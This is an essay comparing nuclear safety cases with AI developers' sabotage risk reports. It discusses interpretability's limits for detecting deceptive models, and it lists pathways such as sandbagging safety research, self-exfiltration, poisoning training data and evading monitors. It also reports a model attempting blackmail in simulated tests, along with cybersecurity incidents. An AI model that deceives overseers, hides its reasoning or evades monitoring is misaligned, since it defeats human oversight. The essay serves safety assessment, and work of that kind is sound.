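Nanda replied to this line of argument in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. The post accepts that tests of behaviour have deep flaws, but objects that people hold interpretability to a lower standard. The tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to measure progress against. Much of a model's behaviour may come from a long tail of messy special cases, and a capable model might learn to make its internals harder to read. Above all, nobody knows whether researchers must understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out deception. Nanda tentatively defines high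 reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To show a miss rate of 0.1% or less with 95% confidence, researchers would have to plant 2,995 faults and find all of them.

Nanda once held the position that the post attacks, and he added a correction saying that Amodei never quite claims interpretability is the only reliable path. Nanda and Amodei differ less than their titles suggest. Nanda wants interpretability as one layer among several, and considers even a weak method useful if its misses differ from those of the other layers. They mainly disagree about how low the miss rate can eventually go. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda later in 2025, reports the view that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

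One reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hidden in the rest. The network would then be a system with specified parts. Another reader replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20 to 50% of even the small parts of a model it covered. Nanda added that harmful behaviour could survive in the exact values of features that researchers thought they understood, or emerge from many parts that each made sense alone. But he regarded feasibility as the main problem. Neuron descriptions have improved since then but are still far from 99.9%.

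Another reply was that internal evidence is necessary, even if imperfect, because a dangerous model might pass every test that a safe one passes. The logic is correct, but internal evidence may still not be good enough. Seth and Sankarapu take a similar position, calling interpretability necessary but not yet sufficient.

Others want to lower the standard of proof. One reader suggested that developers need to know only whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next, which is easier to measure than its complete absence. That helps a developer choose between training methods, but an assessor who has to approve a particular model needs to know how deceptive that model is. Bumpers, a plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, argues that developers can get by without deep understanding. It relies on the hypothesis that if an early, very capable system is dangerously misaligned,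 some known technique, not necessarily one that examines the internals, could probably reveal this before the system does irreparable harm. But a hypothesis that some method will work is weaker evidence than a measured miss rate for the method the developer actually uses.

One reader pointed to the high detection rates initially reported for Apollo's deception probes, but Nanda would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models. Cooney and colleagues' later results support that caution. Nanda was less sure about the distant future, because large numbers of AIs doing research might transform the field. That exception may matter soon, since AI agents already wrote the neuron descriptions in Goodfire's 2026 study.

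Amodei has also come to rely on more than better scans. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* named looking inside a model as one of three things that determine whether people lose control of it. The others are how carefully developers train it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

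Models that keep learning in service would raise a further difficulty, because an inspection covers the weights only as they were when it was done. Nanda expects the methods to keep working unless the later learning takes up a sizeable share of the total training effort, in which case Nanda thinks developers would have the resources to repeat the inspection. They would also have to recheck the miss rate, because it was measured by planting faults in models with a different history.

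## Two kinds of case report: a reactor protection system and frontier AI models

People who approve systems usually have to decide before they have all the evidence they want. British nuclear regulators did so in the early 1990s with Sizewell B, a reactor whose emergency shutdown relied partly on software, and AI companies do so whenever they deploy a new model.

### Sizewell B

Two systems can shut the reactor down. The primary protection system runs on software, while the secondary one uses simpler hardware and covers fewer kinds of emergency. In emergencies that both cover, either can shut the reactor down by itself. The plant's safety case originally required the primary system to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻⁴. The evidence for this was a careful production process, tests, and static analysis, which examines code without running it. According to Bishop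 and colleagues, experts in the nuclear industry could not agree that this evidence gave enough confidence in the 10⁻⁴ figure.

An extensive review of the whole plant's safety case followed. It showed that 10⁻³ would be enough for the primary system, partly because the hardware system could bear a stronger claim. The figure of 10⁻⁷ that Littlewood and Strigini give for the two systems together shows roughly how the trade works. If their failure probabilities could simply be multiplied, software at 10⁻⁴ would need hardware at 10⁻³, and software at 10⁻³ would need hardware at 10⁻⁴. In effect, the review moved a factor of ten from the software to the hardware. (The real argument also considered how often each kind of emergency occurs, and multiplying needs a justification, such as the bound for a channel that may be perfect.)

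The regulators accepted the revised figure because of the production process and the static analysis. Engineers did not run the roughly 46,000 test demands that supported 10⁻³ with high confidence until after the regulators had licensed the reactor.

The evidence available at licensing could therefore support a belief that the software was free of faults, but not an estimate of its failure rate. The secondary system reduced how much anyone needed to know about the software, though it provided no information about it. The statistical tests measured the probability of failure on demand directly, but they came too late to inform the licensing decision.

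The delay mattered because statistical testing can greatly lower the worst-case estimate of failure. Suppose an assessor was 90% sure that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) was below 10⁻⁴. Before any statistical testing, the most pessimistic reading of that belief gives a 10% chance of failure on the next demand. After 4,600 demands without a failure, it gives about 0.011%.

### The confidence that nobody stated

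Bishop and colleagues list several questions that were never clearly answered during licensing: how confident the assessors were in 10⁻³, how confident the regulator needed to be before signing, how far confidence in 10⁻⁴ had fallen short, and, if "sufficiently confident" meant 99%, how the remaining 1% of doubt was handled.

At one stage, the assessors seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, they could claim only 10⁻³ and treat that as the true figure. Bishop and colleagues calculated that, without test results, this reasoning requires 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. The experts at Sizewell had not agreed that their confidence in 10⁻⁴ was sufficient.

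After the licensing, a government study group discussed a rule that confidence should be "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", to match the British rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted it by the time Bishop and colleagues wrote, but the nuclear industry's revised principles began to require independent checks of the finished software, the production process and the test programme. In its 2023 guidance, ONR asks for 95 to 99% confidence, which is closer to what the group wanted.

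### Anthropic's pilot report

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage. It defines sabotage risk as the risk of autonomous, misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible", based on three claims about the model:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
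- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic supports the claim about reliability by citing the model's frequent errors on long tasks, even in programming, where Anthropic had worked hardest to bring out the model's abilities. It supports the claim about concealment with three tests of sabotage skills. In one, the model had to finish an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic admits that better prompting might have produced better sabotage.

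The claim about goals rests mainly on an audit with more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test and hundreds of hours of conversation. The audit found that the model tried blackmail in some extreme simulated situations, though nearly always openly. Anthropic adds that its audit methods had caught the planted faults in both exercises it had run. It made no significant use of interpretability tools, although it expects them to give firmer assurance that a model is not undermining its tests.

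Anthropic then applied this evidence to nine pathways to harm, most of them inside the company, where its models first get powerful access. The table gives Anthropic's ratings of how much reassurance comes from the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals and how much from monitoring and related safeguards.

| Pathway | Actions needed | Lack of dangerous goals | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working badly on purpose across safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
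| Sabotaging selected safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting security holes for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Some, fairly complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaking company secrets | Few, simple | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself out and running on its own | Few, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unmonitored inside the company | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
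| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Many, fairly complex | Strong | Moderate |

All nine arguments rely at least moderately on the claim about goals, so they are not independent. If the model did have a hidden objective, most of them would weaken together, much as sludge in the factory's tank disables both level sensors. Several pathways also have other safeguards, such as ordinary computer security.

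Anthropic considered leaks the hardest pathway to rule out, though also the furthest from direct catastrophe. Its evidence included a small test in which the model came across documents exposing severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI company. The model leaked nothing in 110 runs, ten for each of 11 scenarios. Even if those runs were independent samples of real situations of this kind, they would show with 95% confidence only that the model leaks in fewer than about 2.7% of such situations.

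The report gives no probability of catastrophe because Anthropic says it does not understand the pathways well enough to reach a consensus on a precise figure. At Sizewell, the experts did have a number to assess, but they could not agree on whether the evidence supported it.

Anthropic specified what would invalidate its argument, such as a model that makes less than half as many errors on any of the sabotage tests, or a risky use in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing. The argument covered Claude Opus 4.1, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 already fell outside its conditions when the report appeared.

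### What outside review added

Anthropic asked an internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). According to the report, both endorsed its conclusion about the level of risk but raised doubts about parts of the argument.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disagrees with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. A model may need to think in words to plan a complicated sabotage, but perhaps not to recognise a test or keep quiet about a goal. Training could make such simple responses automatic, so that they leave no trace in the written reasoning. The audit's clean result would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic assumed. METR still thought this unlikely for a model with such limited abilities.

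METR also considered the planted faults a weak test. The auditors had found behaviours that were broad, common and easy to trigger, and in some cases they had access to the training data. Their success is little evidence of whether they would find a rare or sophisticated fault.

METR's questions may have been the most valuable part of the review. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and changed how it trains newer models. Working with METR also helped Anthropic investigate the break-ins that occurred during cybersecurity tests in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent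 cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company came across the transcripts containing the fourth incident while gathering material to share with METR.

### Why Anthropic does not call it a safety case

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a simpler original plan for the argument. It would have given three largely independent reasons for confidence: the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, would not try to, and would be caught if it tried. Each reason would have been enough on its own.

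None of the three arguments held up well enough. Without monitoring, current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that they have no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out that an unusual context might make a model act out of character. No leading developer had all the infrastructure it needed to argue convincingly that it would catch the model. The team ended up defending a few dozen smaller claims and combining them separately for each pathway.

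Bowman avoids the term "safety case" because in other industries it implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not have. Bowman and colleagues add that they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a level set in advance. This is candid, but without a preset level, no result could have counted as a failure.

The work took about six months, most of it spent finding out who inside the company would notice if a model misbehaved, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. It revealed, for example, that an untracked problem with file permissions mattered to two or three of the pathways. Building an argument of this kind can evidently expose weaknesses worth fixing, even if the argument cannot produce a probability.

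### The reports of 2026

Interpretability became part of the argument in the next round. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, again argues that the model has no dangerous, coherent goals. According to METR (2026), the evidence for this claim came from simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring of early use, and outside testing. The report separately claims that the model could not have undermined this assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, as described earlier, Anthropic also used interpretability to check the tests themselves, estimating from the model's internal activity how often it recognised a test without saying so.

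The reports also needed corrections. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic clarified that its attempts to defeat the training monitoring system had covered only one key component. A bound on one component's miss rate does not apply to the whole system without further argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has the most explicit structure so far. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2, and distinguishes three kinds of misalignment.

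| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's rating | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and limited to some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

This resembles a fault tree with words in place of numbers, so nobody can calculate with it. If one reader takes "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that the safeguards work and another takes it to mean 80%, their estimates of the chance of failure (40% and 20%) differ by a factor of two.

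Much of the argument also depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, finding no sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of this claim and, before observing any behaviour, puts the chance of severe misalignment at 10%. If strong covert capabilities and severe misalignment are independent, no number of clean observations can lower the chance of severe misalignment much below 1%. Evidence from a model's internals would be most useful here, provided the model could not also hide from that inspection.

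The overall rating shows how hard such words are to interpret. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when the body said "very low". Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the rating rose to "low" in August, after the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic noted, however, that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". A reader cannot tell from these ratings whether the estimated risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

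The pathways no longer include leaks, which were the hardest to rule out in the pilot. The August report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. The review may catch errors in the reasoning, but an assessor who doubts Claude's honesty can give it little weight.

METR's outside review of the February edition, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concludes that the section does not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR's access has varied. Its review of the August section on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

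Other developers have also let METR examine how they use AI internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment that they had no right to approve before publication, though METR says it was not designed to provide robust accountability. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary, the central finding was that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments, but not to make them hard to shut down. The same summary reports that monitors caught over 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. That is at least a measured rate, but monitors could still have missed almost 20%, and real misbehaviour may look different.

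### Two outside views of frontier safety cases

Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a safety case for a frontier model. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from Bloomfield and Rushby that makes each step of an argument explicit and has assessors search for "defeaters", or reasons why a step might be wrong. Their example was an argument that a model cannot carry out harmful cyberattacks. They found confidence difficult to quantify, but trying to do so helped improve the case.

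If a conclusion depends on thirty claims and an assessor is 99% sure of each, the doubts can add up to 30%, leaving only 70% confidence in the conclusion. Some of the few dozen claims in Anthropic's pilot support one another, so the conclusion may still hold if one of them is false. But an assessor has to know which claims are essential before calculating confidence in the conclusion, and METR complained that the pilot did not make this clear.

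Barrett and colleagues also had language models play a panel of experts who make estimates and then revise them in rounds. Using models makes the procedure easier to repeat but doesn't make the estimates independent, because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases from AI alignment researchers neglect established safety practice. Anthropic's pilot partly supports this objection. Anthropic began by identifying ways harm could occur, brought in independent reviewers and listed the conditions that would invalidate its conclusion, all of which are familiar practices in nuclear engineering. But it set no target level of risk, and it could not say how much each safeguard had to reduce risk.

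The developers were justified in publishing imperfect reports, although this does not make a rating of "low" more accurate. Waiting for methods as mature as the nuclear industry's would have meant publishing nothing while the models were already in use. Bowman's team had spent more than two years on misalignment safety cases, including detailed ones for hypothetical models, and found that working with a real model changed its priorities dramatically. Bowman advises other companies to attempt an adequate report now if they want a good one in a year or two.

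### Whether a frontier model has a second system

At Sizewell, the assessors could rely on a simpler hardware system for the part of the safety argument that the software could not support. The hardware could shut the reactor down by itself, and the assessors could trust it without understanding the software.

The closest equivalent in Anthropic's pilot is the protection of the model's weights. Limits on how much data can leave the data centres, and a rule that two people must approve certain access, work the same way whatever the model's goals are. Engineers can specify and test these controls like any other equipment. Anthropic thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that an agent with an ordinary technical employee's permissions could get past them.

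These controls cover only one of the nine pathways well. No simple device can recognise that a model has quietly chosen a worse experiment or given a minister slanted advice. Anthropic relies on human reviewers and AI monitors for such cases, but reviewers cannot read everything, and an AI monitor is another complex system with an uncertain miss rate. Keeping a model from the public does not help much either. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but the pilot attributed a substantial part of the risk to the company's own use of its models.

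Anthropic could also follow Sizewell by requiring less of the model. The pilot did this to some extent for safety research. Claude did no critical part of that work without frequent human participation, so Anthropic estimated that deliberately poor work would at most triple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard. That argument doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals. But Anthropic expected it to weaken as AI agents took over more of the research, which would require more of the model, not less as at Sizewell.
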